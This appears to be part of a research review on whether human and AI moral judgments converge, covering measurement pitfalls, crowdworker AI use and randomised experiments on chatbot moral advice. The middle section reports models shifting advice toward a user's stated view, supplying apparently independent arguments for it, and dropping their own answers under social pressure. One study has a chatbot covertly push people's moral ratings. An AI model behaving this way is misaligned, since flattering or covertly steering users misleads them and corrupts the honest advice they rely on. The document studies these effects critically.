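The posts dated from July to December 2024, after the GPT models' training data ended. The models could still have recognised the forum's style and repeated its habits, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell each post in neutral language. They asked it three times whether the retelling seemed to come from the forum, and kept only the 7.2% of dilemmas it never linked to the forum. This makes memorisation less likely, but the remaining dilemmas may not be typical of the forum.

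The share of answers calling an act acceptable differed between people and the best GPT models by an average of 25 percentage points. The average difference was 28 points for Claude models and 22 for a panel of several models, each supplying some of the answers. Models matched people well when at least 90% of people agreed with each other. On the most divisive dilemmas, the difference rose to about 34 points for the GPT models and 30 for the panel. Telling a model to answer as someone of a particular age and gender did not improve on the best GPT results.

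Part of the reason is that models tended to give the same verdict almost every time, even when people were evenly split. A model that always calls an act acceptable is 5 percentage points away from people on a dilemma where 95% of them agree with it, but 50 points away on one where only half do. It could understand both dilemmas and still score much worse on the one that divides people.

This habit can also make human and model judgments converge when the model has influenced no one. If 60% of people condemn an act and a model condemns it every time, the gap is 40 points. If public debate then raises the share of people who condemn the act to 90%, the gap falls to 10 points, even if nobody asked the model.

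The models gave the reasons that people most often give and left out many of the less common ones. The researchers sorted the values in people's and models' explanations into 60 categories. The ten values that models mentioned most made up 81.6% of all their mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Nine values appeared in both top tens. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

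Models also match some populations better than others. *One Model, Many Morals* compared 13 models' answers to dilemmas in six languages with the majority judgments of people who read the dilemmas in the same language. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. We would expect this pattern if models get their moral judgments from text, because most of their training text is in English. But the models could also have scored low in Hindi because they understand it less well, so the pattern does not show that they hold English speakers' values.

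### The same verdict for different reasons

Newer models match majority verdicts well on simpler questions. Machidon tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 on short cases, each judged by three people from a pool of five. The models gave the majority's verdict 88% to 89% of the time. Pairs of people agreed with each other about as often, although matching one person is harder than matching a majority.

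Agreement on reasons was much lower. When people and models judged an everyday case to be wrong, they could choose one or more of ten principles to explain why, including harm, honesty and gratitude. The study measured overlap by dividing the number of principles that two respondents both chose by the number that at least one of them chose. If one person chose harm and honesty and another chose harm and gratitude, the overlap would be 0.33. Average overlap was 0.42 between two people, 0.35 between a person and a model, and 0.69 between two of the three leading models.

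These figures support a weaker conclusion than the title *Agreement Is Not Alignment* might suggest. People disagreed with the models about reasons only a little more than they disagreed with one another, and five people are too few to represent the public. The clearer finding is that the models resembled one another much more than the people did. People who consult different companies' chatbots may therefore still hear similar reasons.

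The low overlap also matters when looking for AI influence. Someone persuaded by a chatbot might adopt its reasons as well as its verdict, while someone who reached the same verdict through a film or a friend would be less likely to share those reasons. A score based only on verdicts cannot capture this difference.

### Models that yield during a conversation

A model can move towards a person fastest by changing its answer while they talk. *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 48,000 simulated conversations with four models. The study used 200 dilemmas on which reasonable people could disagree, each with one reason for an action and one against. A scripted user described the dilemma and asked what to do. In some conversations the user also stated a view early on, either "I think I should" or "I think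 I should not" take the action. Another AI model then scored the final advice from −1 (definitely do not do it) to 1 (definitely do it). Two people checked a sample of these scores, and theirs exactly matched the AI model's in 86% of cases.

GPT-5.4 Pro and two Gemini models moved towards the user's view by 0.04 to 0.13 points on average, or 2% to 6.5% of the scale's two-point range. The largest shift in a single case was 1.5 points, enough to turn advice against an action into a clear recommendation. Claude Opus 4.6 did not move significantly towards the user.

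The average shifts were small, and other features of a conversation mattered more. On the everyday dilemmas, a relevant new fact, such as a practical obstacle, moved the advice by up to 0.66 points, which is reasonable because advice should change with the facts. But reversing the order of the same two arguments switched the models between recommending an action and advising against it in 13% to 22% of cases. When the user raised the arguments in separate messages, the models gave more weight to the second one.

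Tennant and colleagues also found that after a user stated a view, the models more often used language that justified it, especially in their next reply. The user would then see what looked like an independent argument for their own opinion. The experiment may understate how far models shift toward users' views in practice, because its users stated their view only once and conversations lasted at most five exchanges. A real user might repeat an opinion, argue for it or become upset.

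Models also change their answers when told that other people disagree. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, asked nine older models moral questions with two possible answers, then asked again, adding that experts or most people preferred the other answer. With the most forceful wording, the models abandoned their first answer about 37% of the time. The rate ranged from about 11% to about 65% across models.

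Kim and Flanigan concluded that models are "direction-blind" about morality, because they gave in equally often whether the pressure was towards the answer in the benchmark's key or away from it. The evidence for this is weak. Before any pressure, the models matched the key on only 50.3% of the moral questions, which is about chance. Models in *One Model, Many Morals* scored at least 0.77 out of 1 on English questions from the same public collection, which suggests that something was wrong with the format or the key in Kim and Flanigan's newer experiment. In both conditions the pressure contradicted the model's first answer, and it was classed as "helpful" or "misleading" only according to the key. If the key was unrelated to how the models judged the questions, the two rates would be about equal whether or not the models were direction-blind. The experiment still shows that many models dropped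 their own moral answers when told that others disagreed.

Chatbots' tendency to yield to users complicates any attempt to study influence through saved conversations. If a user and a chatbot disagree at the start and agree at the end, the chatbot may be the one that changed its position. To find a model's usual position, a researcher therefore has to ask in a new conversation, without stating a view. The change normally ends with the conversation, and the next user gets the usual answer. It can last longer if the company trains the model on users' reactions, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

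### Changes between versions

Training on human feedback can change whose opinions a model resembles. Dillion and colleagues cite the 2023 paper *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* by Santurkar and others, which compared models' answers with those of different groups of Americans. GPT models tended to overrepresent the views of liberal, well-educated people with higher incomes. Some models without training on human feedback were closer to moderates, people with lower incomes, and Protestants or Catholics. So after a company starts training a model on human feedback, whether researchers find convergence may depend on whom they survey.

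Training on human answers does not always bring a model closer to people. Schröder and colleagues compared Meta's Llama-3.1 70B with Centaur, a version that other researchers had trained further on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. Both models' judgments correlated with people's at 0.99 on the original moral scenarios. On the reworded ones, the correlations were 0.64 for Llama and 0.61 for Centaur. The extra human data made almost no difference, perhaps because little of it concerned moral judgments of this kind.

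New versions may also agree with people more because they understand the questions better. Machidon tested two sizes of Gemma, an open model from Google. The smaller one matched the majority on 78.5% of questions and the larger one on 85.9%. Most of the improvement came from questions about which of two situations was better for the people involved. The smaller model was right on 50.5% of these, about what guessing would achieve, and the larger one on 87.9%. The smaller model probably did poorly because it misunderstood the questions, not because it had an unusual view of human welfare. A company that replaced it with the larger one would see agreement rise for reasons that had little to do with a change in its own values or the public's.

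A changing standard can raise scores in a similar way. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that its models followed the Model Spec much better than its best system from May 2024 had. It attributed most of the improvement to better training and some to changes in its policies. OpenAI found further improvement in 2026, and said a small part of it came from testing older models against newer rules that they had never been trained to follow. Comparisons with public opinion have the same problem. An older model can agree with people less because people's views have changed, and a newer one can appear to have improved only because its developers trained it on more recent views.

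This evidence shows that a model's moral answers can change from one version to the next and that human judgments are among the causes, but not that a change in public opinion caused a particular change in a model. To test that, a researcher could choose a question on which public opinion shifted sharply at a known time and put it to versions whose training data ended before and after the shift. If only the later versions' answers changed, and in the same direction as public opinion, that would be good evidence that the models followed it. The stored older versions would also serve as frozen models for comparison.

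### Rules that follow public consultation

Companies also follow the public on purpose. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. It had four steps:

1. OpenAI chose prompts on which people might reasonably want a chatbot to behave differently, and used AI models to write four answers to each.
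2. Each participant ranked the answers to between five and 20 prompts and explained the ranking.
3. GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI model, ranked the same answers by how well they followed the Model Spec.
4. OpenAI looked for patterns where the two rankings differed and turned them into proposed changes to the document. Researchers drafted some of the proposals and an AI model drafted others.

Participants agreed with the model's reading of the Model Spec about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Some of the resulting proposals clarified ambiguous wording, while others would have changed a principle. OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others and set the rest aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. Its reviewers also considered risks that participants could not judge from individual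 answers, such as whether a more permissive rule would make mass political persuasion easier.

Some of the 80% agreement may have come from GPT-5 Thinking's earlier training and not from the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had learned from data about human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the document. OpenAI also did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

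OpenAI has continued to seek outside views. In its 2026 account of how it revises the Model Spec, it listed public feedback as one of four regular sources of changes, along with problems that staff notice, new safety policies and new products. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and a group of staff from different departments approves the final text, so public opinion can change the rules only through the company's own decisions.

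This is the clearest evidence of reverse causation, because OpenAI describes how it deliberately changes its rules in response to people's preferences. It is weaker evidence about moral judgments, because participants judged how a chatbot should answer, not whether an act is wrong. Someone may firmly believe that abortion is wrong and still want a chatbot to stay neutral about it. If OpenAI followed that person's wishes, the model might stop giving a verdict and so agree with them less often.

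Evidence that models follow people also does not count against people following models, since *a* and *b* in the gap equation can both be positive. Participants in OpenAI's consultation could add criteria, but they mainly ranked answers that AI models had written, and their experience with AI varied. If chatbots had already changed some participants' idea of a good answer, OpenAI would have recorded that influence as public opinion.

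## Why people's recorded answers change without AI persuasion

People often answer the same moral question differently a few days apart, even when nobody has tried to persuade them. Whole countries also change their moral views over decades, and did so long before chatbots existed. So anyone who records people's moral judgments before and after they start using AI will probably find changes, whether or not AI caused them.

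### The same question a few days later

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people, without giving them any AI advice, which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight details described each patient, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life they would gain and whether they had committed violent crimes. Each session had 60 choices, and six pairs of patients came up twice in every session, with the details in a new order so people would be less likely to recognise them. Sessions were about two days apart on average, and 404 people completed at least three.

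People changed their answer about the same pair of patients 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They did so least often when nearly every detail favoured one patient, and more often when the details conflicted.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, had found the same pattern in a smaller study with up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of its two experiments, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time when almost everyone preferred the same patient, and 86% to 88% of the time when people were divided. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* found that models also match people worst on divisive questions. So people's answers are least stable on the questions where agreement with AI has the most room to rise.

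Psychologists had measured this unsteadiness before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so chatbots cannot explain it. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five, then repeated them six to eight days later. On a seven-point scale, 49% of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint to the opposite verdict. If a later study found that 14% of verdicts reversed in the week after people consulted a chatbot, the chatbot might have had no effect.

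### Wavering or a new way of deciding

A person may change an answer because the choice is hard and they waver, or because they now weigh things differently. Keswani and colleagues tried to separate the two. They measured wavering by how often a person gave their usual answer when shown the same pair of patients repeatedly. Someone who saw a pair ten times and chose the same patient eight times scored 0.8.

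To detect a new way of deciding, they fitted a statistical formula to each person's choices in each session. The formula estimated how much weight the person gave to each detail, such as years of life gained. They then applied the formulas from two sessions to 10,000 random pairs of patients and checked how often both formulas picked the same patient, allowing for chance:

*stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

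If the formulas agree on 80% of pairs and chance alone would produce 50%, the stability is 0.6.

The researchers divided the 404 people at the midpoint of each measure. Of these, 147 were stable on both measures and 153 were unstable on both. Another 55 gave unsteady answers although their formulas changed little, as we would expect from people who kept their values but wavered over hard cases. The remaining 49 gave steady answers while their formulas changed. People with steady answers tended to rely on fewer details as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered most to them or become tired, and we cannot tell which from their choices alone.

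The separation is imperfect, because 60 choices give only a rough estimate of how someone weighs eight details. A careless person could get a different formula every session even if their values stayed the same. The 153 people who were unstable on both measures therefore may not have changed their moral views.

Wavering also affects agreement with AI. Keswani and colleagues trained small AI models to predict each person's choices from a single session, then tested them on later sessions. For people who were unstable on both measures, the predictions became less accurate over time in three of four tests. This drop in agreement happened within days, even though the models had not changed and nobody had tried to persuade the participants.

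### Two decades of change before chatbots

Public opinion can also move a long way without AI. Every May, the polling company Gallup telephones a new random sample of US adults and asks whether they consider various acts morally acceptable or morally wrong. Gallup (2026) gives these figures for gay or lesbian relations:

| Year | 2001 | 2005 | 2009 | 2013 | 2017 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
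| Morally acceptable (%) | 40 | 45 | 49 | 59 | 63 | 69 | 71 | 64 | 62 |

In Gallup's polls, moral acceptance of same-sex relations rose by 31 points between 2001 and May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release. Changes in wording may account for a little of this, since in most years up to 2008 Gallup asked about "homosexual behavior" or "homosexual relations". But the wording has stayed the same since 2009, and acceptance rose by 22 points from then until 2022.

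These figures allow a placebo test. If a frozen model answers "acceptable" 90% of the time, the gap between its answers and the poll shrinks from 50 points in 2001 to 19 in 2022. Anyone who treated a shrinking gap as a sign of AI influence would find a great deal of influence in those years, even though the public had no such chatbot to consult. In the gap equation, the whole rise in "acceptable" answers comes from *u*, the outside push.

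As chatbots spread after 2022, the gap between this imaginary model and the public would have widened to 28 points. That doesn't show that chatbots turned people against gay relations. Gallup reported that Republicans drove the seven-point fall in acceptance in 2023. Chance may also have contributed, because each result has a margin of error of about five points, which gives the difference between two results a margin of about seven. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole decline, because acceptance averaged 69% from 2020 to 2022 and has not risen above 64% since.

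### Less noise can look like more agreement

When people's answers are unsteady, their correlation with a model's answers is lower than it would otherwise be. Anything that makes the answers steadier will raise it. The size of the effect depends on reliability, the share of the variation in a set of answers that reflects real differences and not noise:

*observed correlation = true correlation × √(human reliability × model reliability)*

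Suppose the true correlation between people's judgments and a model's is 0.8, and the model's reliability is also 0.8. If human reliability is 0.6, the observed correlation is 0.8 × √(0.8 × 0.6), or 0.55. If human reliability rises to 0.9 and nobody changes their mind, the observed correlation rises to 0.8 × √(0.8 × 0.9), or 0.68.

A research team could raise the measured agreement between human and AI moral judgments just by hiring more raters. If one rater's answers have a reliability of 0.6 and raters make their errors independently, the average of six raters has a reliability of 0.9. Clearer questions, more attentive raters, or a newer model that answers more consistently would also raise agreement.

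Researchers can correct for noise by asking people and the model the same questions twice, estimating the reliability of each, and dividing out its effect. In the example, 0.55 and 0.68 would both become 0.8. The reliability estimate has to match the kind of score being corrected. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found a correlation of 0.66 between individuals' first and second ratings, but many agreement scores use averages over many people, which are usually much steadier.

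Reducing noise also cannot raise a correlation much when it is already very high. In the study by Dillion and colleagues, GPT-3.5's ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. Since a true correlation cannot exceed 1, the reliabilities of the two sets of ratings, multiplied together, must have been at least 0.90, which leaves little noise to remove.

Average distance has a similar weakness. Suppose 90% of people think an act is wrong and a model always outputs "wrong", which makes the true gap 10 points. If everyone mistakenly gives the opposite of their real view 10% of the time, only 82% of recorded answers will be "wrong" (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and the gap will appear to be 18 points. If a clearer question cuts the mistakes to 2%, the recorded figure rises to 88% and the gap falls to about 12 points. Adding raters would not fix this, because more people hold the majority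 view, so more answers flip away from it than toward it.

### Different people, different answers

Agreement can rise because new raters have replaced earlier ones. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 81% of adults under 35 said gay or lesbian relations were morally acceptable, compared with 48% of those aged 55 or over. A pool of raters drawn equally from these two groups would show about 65% acceptance. If four-fifths of the pool came from the younger group, acceptance would be about 74%, even though nobody had changed their mind.

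Gallup reduces this problem by weighting its results to match the country's mix of ages, education levels, party loyalties and other characteristics. A company that hires a few dozen raters is less protected from it. Suppose 40 raters give an act an average rating of 50, and ten of them leave. If the remaining 30 still average 50 and the ten replacements average 70, the pool's average rises to 55.

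Studies that follow the same people can have this problem too, because some participants drop out. Keswani and colleagues began with 1,410 people, but only 404 gave valid answers in three or more sessions. If careless participants drop out first, later answers will look more consistent than earlier ones. Comparing only people who answered both times avoids this false trend, but those people may not be typical.

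Public opinion can also shift without anyone changing their mind, because older people die and younger people reach adulthood. This is a real change in what the public thinks, unlike a change of raters. Surveys that draw a new sample each year, such as Gallup's, cannot by themselves distinguish this turnover from persuasion.

### Extreme answers drift back

An unusually high or low answer is often partly an accident, such as a misread question or a bad mood. The next answer tends to be closer to the average, an effect called regression to the mean. If the average and spread of answers stay the same, the expected second answer is:

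*average + correlation × (first answer − average)*

Suppose people rate an act from 0 to 100, the average is 50, and first and second answers correlate at 0.66, the figure Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found. People who first answered 10 will average about 24 the second time, and people who first answered 90 will average about 76. If a model's rating is 70, the low group's average moves from 60 points away to 46, and the high group's from 20 to 6. A researcher who recruited only people with extreme views and let them talk to the model between the two surveys might conclude that it had persuaded both groups.

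Across the whole population there would be no convergence. People who first answered 70, the same as the model, would average about 63 the next time and so appear to move away from it. The apparent convergence comes from selecting extreme cases, which can be questions as well as people. If a team surveys 100 moral questions and repeats the ten with the widest gaps between people and a model, most of those gaps will probably have narrowed.

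Researchers can test for the model's influence by comparing its users with people who gave equally extreme first answers but do not use it. Both groups' answers will move back toward the average, so only a difference between the groups would be evidence of influence.

### Raters who submit a model's answer

A rater can also ask a chatbot for an answer and submit it as their own. Suppose people rate an act at 50 on average, a model rates it at 70, and 10% of raters submit the model's rating. The recorded average is then 52 (0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 70), and the gap between people and the model shrinks from 20 points to 18. AI has changed the data, but it may not have changed any rater's moral judgment.

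Early estimates suggested that using AI to complete paid online tasks might be very common. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to summarise medical research, and estimated that 33% to 46% of the 46 summaries came from AI. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) repeated the task on Prolific, a site that specialises in research participants, and estimated about 30%. Telling people not to use AI and showing them the text as a picture, so they could not copy it, cut the rate by almost half.

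Summarising medical papers is tedious work that a chatbot can do easily, so these figures are weak evidence about moral ratings. Later studies covered more typical research. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* used keystroke records to look for answers that participants could not have typed themselves. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for copying and pasting in a survey about drones and privacy, and asked participants whether they had used AI. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 regular users with records of their work on Prolific.

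The last column applies each estimate to the example above, as if everyone who used AI had submitted the model's 70:

| Study | Site and date of the work | Estimated AI use | Recorded average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Mechanical Turk, 2023 | 33–46% | 56.6–59.2 |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Prolific, 2023 | about 30% | 56 |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* | Prolific, 2025 | about 9% | 51.8 |
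| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, 2025 | 8% | 51.6 |
| Xu and Malkin | Mechanical Turk, 2025 | 84% | 66.7 |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, 2022–2026 | 1% | 50.2 |

The 1% figure has the broadest basis, covering 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies. It may be too low, because most of the 408 people also used other chatbots, whose records the researchers did not have. It may also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the group used ChatGPT at least weekly. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other short fixed answers, and 55% involved subjective answers.

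Sehgal and colleagues also found no detectable increase in AI use over more than three years. A constant share of copied answers would narrow the gap between human and AI judgments only once. Copied answers could produce steadily rising agreement only if their share kept rising, so they are a poor explanation for convergence on Prolific since 2022. They could still badly affect a particular project, because 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, and a small panel might include several of those workers. Agreement with models could also jump if a project moved from Prolific to Mechanical Turk.

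Some survey answers may not come from people. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a 2026 study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies as probably automated, but 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that AI could complete surveys undetected, objected that outside researchers could not test the tool.

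### Telling copied answers from changed minds

Researchers often rely on weak signs of AI use. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers online, and 44 had noticed AI-written ones. The signs they mentioned most were an AI-like style and unusually fast completion. Yet in Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users were slower, typically taking about ten minutes compared with about six for everyone else, though the difference could have been due to chance.

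Style is no help when a rater only clicks a number. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, proposed a method for such cases, which would work like this for moral questions:

1. The researcher puts the questions to a model and sets aside, for example, all the acts that it calls wrong.
2. The researcher counts how often two raters give the same verdict on the same act from this set.
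3. The researcher then compares one rater's verdict on one act with the other rater's verdict on a different act from the set, and counts how often those match.

Raters who think for themselves should match more often on the same act than on different acts, because some acts are more clearly wrong than others. A rater who copies the model calls every act in the set wrong, so the two counts are about equal and the rater's score is close to zero. In simulations based on real rating data, the method was good at finding raters who copied a model or answered at random. It is less reliable at finding raters who form a view and then blend it with the model's.

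A more basic limitation for research on AI influence is that the method cannot distinguish people who copied a chatbot's answers from people it had sincerely persuaded to share all its judgments, since both would score close to zero. A researcher could tell them apart by questioning the same people again in person, without access to a chatbot. Those who had copied should return to their own views, while those who had changed their minds should mostly repeat the model's answers, apart from the usual variation when people answer the same questions twice.

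## Randomised experiments on AI moral advice

In a randomised experiment, the researcher randomly chooses which participants get an AI model's advice, then compares their judgments with those of the other participants. If the groups are large, each will contain about the same share of churchgoers, students and people who were about to change their minds anyway. A clear difference between the groups' judgments is therefore evidence that the advice had an effect.

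Unlike an agreement score, a randomised experiment can separate AI influence from a common cause, such as a film about slaughterhouses, because the film equally affects the group that gets AI advice and the group that does not. Suppose the film makes four more people in every hundred condemn factory farming, and a chatbot's advice adds six more in one group. Condemnation rises by ten points with the advice and by four without it, so the advice accounts for the six-point difference. The researcher can work this out without knowing about the film. Wavering and regression to the mean cancel out in the same way.

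Experiments also rule out reverse causation, in which people's judgments change the AI's. The researcher can show everyone the same stored text or use a frozen model, which cannot learn from the participants. A live chatbot may still shift toward a participant's view during a conversation, so the researcher should record only the participant's own judgments.

In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), 32% of participants reversed their verdict on one dilemma after an AI model argued against it, and 37% did so on another. The study had no comparison group that heard counterarguments from a person, so a human opponent might have changed just as many minds.

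The cleanest design randomly assigns people to two groups and gives the groups opposite advice on the same question. Both groups spend about as long on the question, and only the direction of the advice differs. But people may still follow the advice because they think the researcher wants them to, which would make the groups' judgments differ just as real persuasion would.

### Opposite advice on the same dilemma

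*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports an early experiment of this kind. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the researchers asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Because it sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, they could keep three answers on each side and show each participant one of them, chosen at random.

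Participants then judged one of two versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about a runaway tram that will kill five people. In the switch version, someone can divert the tram onto a track where it will kill one person. In the bridge version, someone can stop it by pushing a stranger into its path. In both versions, people approved of the sacrifice more often when the advice favoured it. When the researchers attributed the advice to a human moral adviser, it reversed the majority's verdict on the bridge version. The advice had nearly the same effect when they told people it came from ChatGPT.

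Afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have given the same verdict without the advice. Participants had been assigned to groups at random, so the groups' verdicts without advice should have been about the same on average. But the verdicts participants said they would have given differed according to the advice they had read, so many of the 80% must have been wrong. People's own accounts are therefore a poor measure of AI influence.

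The main weakness is that Krügel and colleagues analysed only 767 of the 1,851 people they recruited. As they had planned, they excluded everyone who could not afterwards identify both the adviser and the advice. But people who remember advice may be those who took it seriously, and excluding participants after they have read it can make the randomised groups less alike.

ChatGPT no longer gives the advice tested in these experiments. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that its answers to such dilemmas put more weight on saving the greater number from one version to the next. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that by 2025 ChatGPT recognised the trolley problem and no longer took a side.

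Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used everyday dilemmas rather than ones few people ever face, such as whom a tram should kill. In one, someone has promised to sell an uncle a laptop for $200 and then finds that it would fetch $300 online. In their first study, 189 people in the UK read six such dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice from GPT-4o favouring either the selfish or the unselfish option. On a 100-point scale, people who got selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who got unselfish advice. Whether the researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to a philosopher with a PhD made no significant difference, although people rated the philosopher as more trustworthy.

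Advice that people thought came from AI had a significant effect in only three of the six dilemmas. The later studies by Landes and colleagues used two of those three, so their results probably overstate how much such advice influences people on moral questions in general.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, used live conversation instead of written advice. They instructed one version of GPT-4o to reason from moral rules, such as a rule against harming people, and another to reason only from overall consequences. First, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, each person discussed all 20 with one of the two chatbots, assigned at random, judging each one again after discussing it. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone again.

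All 20 dilemmas involved harming someone. In ten of them the harm led to a better result overall, so rules and consequences pointed in different directions. In the other ten it did not, so both counted against it. From these answers, the researchers calculated two scores for each person:

*consequences score = share of unhelpful harms rejected − share of helpful harms rejected*

*rules score = share of helpful harms rejected ÷ (1 − consequences score)*

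Someone who rejects nine of the ten unhelpful harms and six of the ten helpful ones has a consequences score of 0.3 and a rules score of 0.86 (0.6 ÷ 0.7). The table gives the average scores in standard deviations, with zero as the average over everyone and all three sessions:

| Chatbot | Score | Before | With the chatbot | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Rules | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
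| Rules | Consequences | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Consequences | Rules | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Consequences | Consequences | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The two groups had almost identical scores before the conversations, but afterwards they differed by about 0.9 standard deviations on each score. This is strong evidence that a chatbot can change people's answers to moral dilemmas in either direction, depending on its instructions. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect is in ordinary use, since few people discuss 20 dilemmas in one sitting with a chatbot that applies the same moral theory to all of them.

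### Deferring to advice or being convinced by it

People who follow advice defer when they adopt a judgment because the adviser gave it, and are convinced when they weigh the adviser's reasons and find them good. Both count as AI influence, but someone who defers to a chatbot may change their mind again when a new version gives different advice, while someone who was convinced has their own reasons to keep the view.

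If people defer to advisers they trust, a bad record should make an adviser less persuasive. Landes and colleagues tested this with 490 people, who judged one of two dilemmas and then asked a chatbot for advice on other problems. The researchers had told the chatbot to give half of them useless answers. When one participant asked about teammates who weren't doing their share of the work, it recommended daily interpretive dance. Everyone then read selfish or unselfish advice on the original dilemma and judged the dilemma again.

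People rated the chatbot with a bad record as far less trustworthy than the one with a good record, but they followed its final advice just as much. Selfish advice made answers about 18 points more selfish in both groups. Unselfish advice made answers about 6 points less selfish when the chatbot had a good record and about 11 points less selfish when it had a bad one, but this difference was not statistically significant.

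In the next study, all 663 participants got a recommendation to choose the selfish option, but the reasons given for it varied. One group got sensible reasons, another got only a neutral summary of the dilemma, and a third got absurd reasons, including a warning that laptops become sentient and may resent a low price. Answers became about 7 points more selfish with the neutral summary and about 10 points more selfish with sensible reasons, a difference that was not statistically significant. With absurd reasons, answers became about 7 points less selfish, which the researchers had not predicted.

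Landes and colleagues concluded that people check advice for obvious nonsense and defer to it if they find none. *Justification optional*, the published version of the 2025 paper on ChatGPT's trolley advice, also found that its 1,269 participants followed advice no more readily when it came with reasons. The result was the same when participants thought a human had advised them, so deferring to advice may have little to do with AI.

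But some people in the group given no reasons may have partly convinced themselves rather than simply deferring. The summary reminded them that the laptop would sell for $100 more online, which is the main reason to break the promise, and the recommendation may have led them to give that reason more weight. To rule this out, a researcher could recommend an option whose advantages are hard to see without an explanation. If people followed that recommendation equally often with and without reasons, deference would be the better explanation.

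### Whether the change lasts

A change that disappears within an hour could still affect a decision made during that hour, but it would not gradually change public opinion. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, part of the change remained after two weeks. By then, the difference between the groups had shrunk from 0.90 to 0.52 standard deviations on the rules score and from 0.94 to 0.77 on the consequences score.

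The researchers took this as a sign that people had accepted the chatbot's principles as their own. But the follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas, so a simpler explanation is that people remembered some of their earlier verdicts. The researchers thought the two-week gap would limit this. New dilemmas would have been a better test, because people could have answered them in the chatbot's way only if they had learned something more general than a list of verdicts.

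Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, also followed people for two weeks. They asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). The acts included a manager promoting a relative who performs badly and a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler. After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. For four acts, the chatbot tried to change the person's rating without saying so. For the other four, it chatted about neutral topics, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs.

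The chatbot had no position of its own. If someone's first rating was above 5, it argued for a more lenient view, and if the rating was below 5, it argued for a stricter one. These are the average ratings of participants who completed the follow-up:

| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
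| Neutral topic (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The chatbot always pushed people away from the end of the scale nearer their initial rating, and regression to the mean would move their ratings in the same direction. The neutral average cannot show this regression because it started close to the middle, so high ratings that fell and low ratings that rose would largely cancel out.

Teng and colleagues addressed this concern by splitting the neutral ratings into those that started above 5 and those that started below it. Neither half changed significantly in the five minutes between the first two ratings, while the ratings that the chatbot had argued about did. This is good evidence of an immediate effect, but the study compared five minutes' discussion with none, so a conversation with a friend about the same act might have changed the ratings as much.

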